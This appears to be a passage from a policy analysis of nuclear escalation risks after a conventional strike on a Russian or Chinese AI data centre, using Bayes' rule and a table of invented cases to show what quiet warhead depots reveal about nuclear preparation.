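The first of two dangerous stages is the missile's flight, when sensors may show where it is heading but not what it carries. Russian officers would have only minutes to interpret a ballistic missile, and Russia has weapons that could be launched in that time. If Russia's system waits for nuclear explosions, the impact would show that the warhead was conventional and the launch sequence would stop. If the Russians and Americans who describe launch on warning as a real option are right, the minutes before impact would be the most dangerous. A large salvo would be more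 dangerous than a single missile, partly because Soviet officers expected a real attack to be large.

China would be much less able to make a fatal mistake while the incoming weapons were in flight, because most of its missiles probably have no warheads mounted. This is the clearest case of separate storage making an AI-related strike less dangerous. The benefit depends on China keeping warheads off its new silo missiles, and would shrink if China moved towards launching on warning.

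Once the missile landed, the Chinese or Russian government would know that the attack was conventional but would have to guess whether another was coming. China could retaliate with conventional missiles against American bases in Asia, or against data centres within range. It could also raise the alert of its nuclear forces as a warning, as its published alert scheme allows under a nuclear threat. Russia could answer with conventional missiles or cyberattacks, and might add nuclear threats, as it has done during its war in Ukraine. Knowing how either country stores or locks its warheads would not help an attacker much in predicting which of these responses its leaders would choose.

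An attacker can reduce the risk by keeping the strike small, avoiding ballistic missiles and telling the victim what it is doing. Each measure has a drawback. A small strike may not stop the project, since a cautious owner will have copies of its models elsewhere. A warning gives the victim time to move people and data or to shoot the missiles down.

### What a quiet depot is worth

Use controls are more useful as a source of warning. If a country has to move warheads before it can use them, an attacker can watch the depots for movement. Seeing none is reassuring only to the extent that the attacker would detect preparations.

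Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a country has begun to prepare nuclear weapons for use after a strike on one of its data centres. Satellites show no warhead movement. If the country is not preparing, there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing no movement, because a routine convoy occasionally appears. If it is preparing, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that satellites would miss it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

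(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0055, or about 0.6 per cent.

In 10,000 such crises, the country would prepare in 500, and satellites would miss the preparation in 50 of those. It would not prepare in the other 9,500, and satellites would detect nothing in 9,025 of them. So satellites would detect nothing in 9,075 crises, and the country would be preparing in only 50 of those.

Suppose instead that satellites would miss preparation 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because the country stores warheads underground beside its silos. Preparation would then be hidden in 300 of the 9,325 quiet cases, and the analyst's estimate would fall only to about 3.2 per cent. An analyst who still assumed a 10 per cent miss rate would understate the danger by a factor of nearly six.

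If the warheads are already on the missiles, preparation may involve no movement. Satellites would then detect nothing 95 per cent of the time whether or not the country was preparing, so detecting nothing would leave the estimated probability of preparation at 5 per cent.

| Invented case | Starting estimate | Chance of missing preparation | Estimate if satellites see nothing | Estimate if they see movement |
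|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in distant depots | 5% | 10% | 0.6% | 49% |
| Warheads stored beside silos | 5% | 60% | 3.2% | 30% |
| Warheads already on missiles | 5% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Warheads beside silos, after a more provocative strike | 20% | 60% | 14% | 67% |

The last column is a reason for caution in the other direction. Even in the first case, where satellites detect nearly everything, a sighting means preparation only about half the time, because although routine convoys are rare, real preparation is too. False alarms would probably increase after an attack, because a government might move warheads simply to protect them. If it did so in 30 per cent of the cases when it had no plan to use them, a sighting in the first case would raise the estimate only to about 14 per cent, and an attacker that treated every convoy as the start of a nuclear strike would usually be wrong.

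China may be moving from the first case towards the second as it builds underground sites near its silos, and towards the third if it starts to keep warheads on missiles. Russia's silo missiles have been in the third case since the 1960s, so inactivity at Russian depots is some evidence about its non-strategic weapons but not about its main strategic force.

The starting estimate also makes a large difference, and analysts cannot get it from information about depots. It depends on how much the victim valued the project, how many people died and whether its leaders think a larger attack is coming. An analyst who starts at 20 per cent, because the strike killed leading scientists and cut military communications, would still be at about 14 per cent after satellites found nothing.
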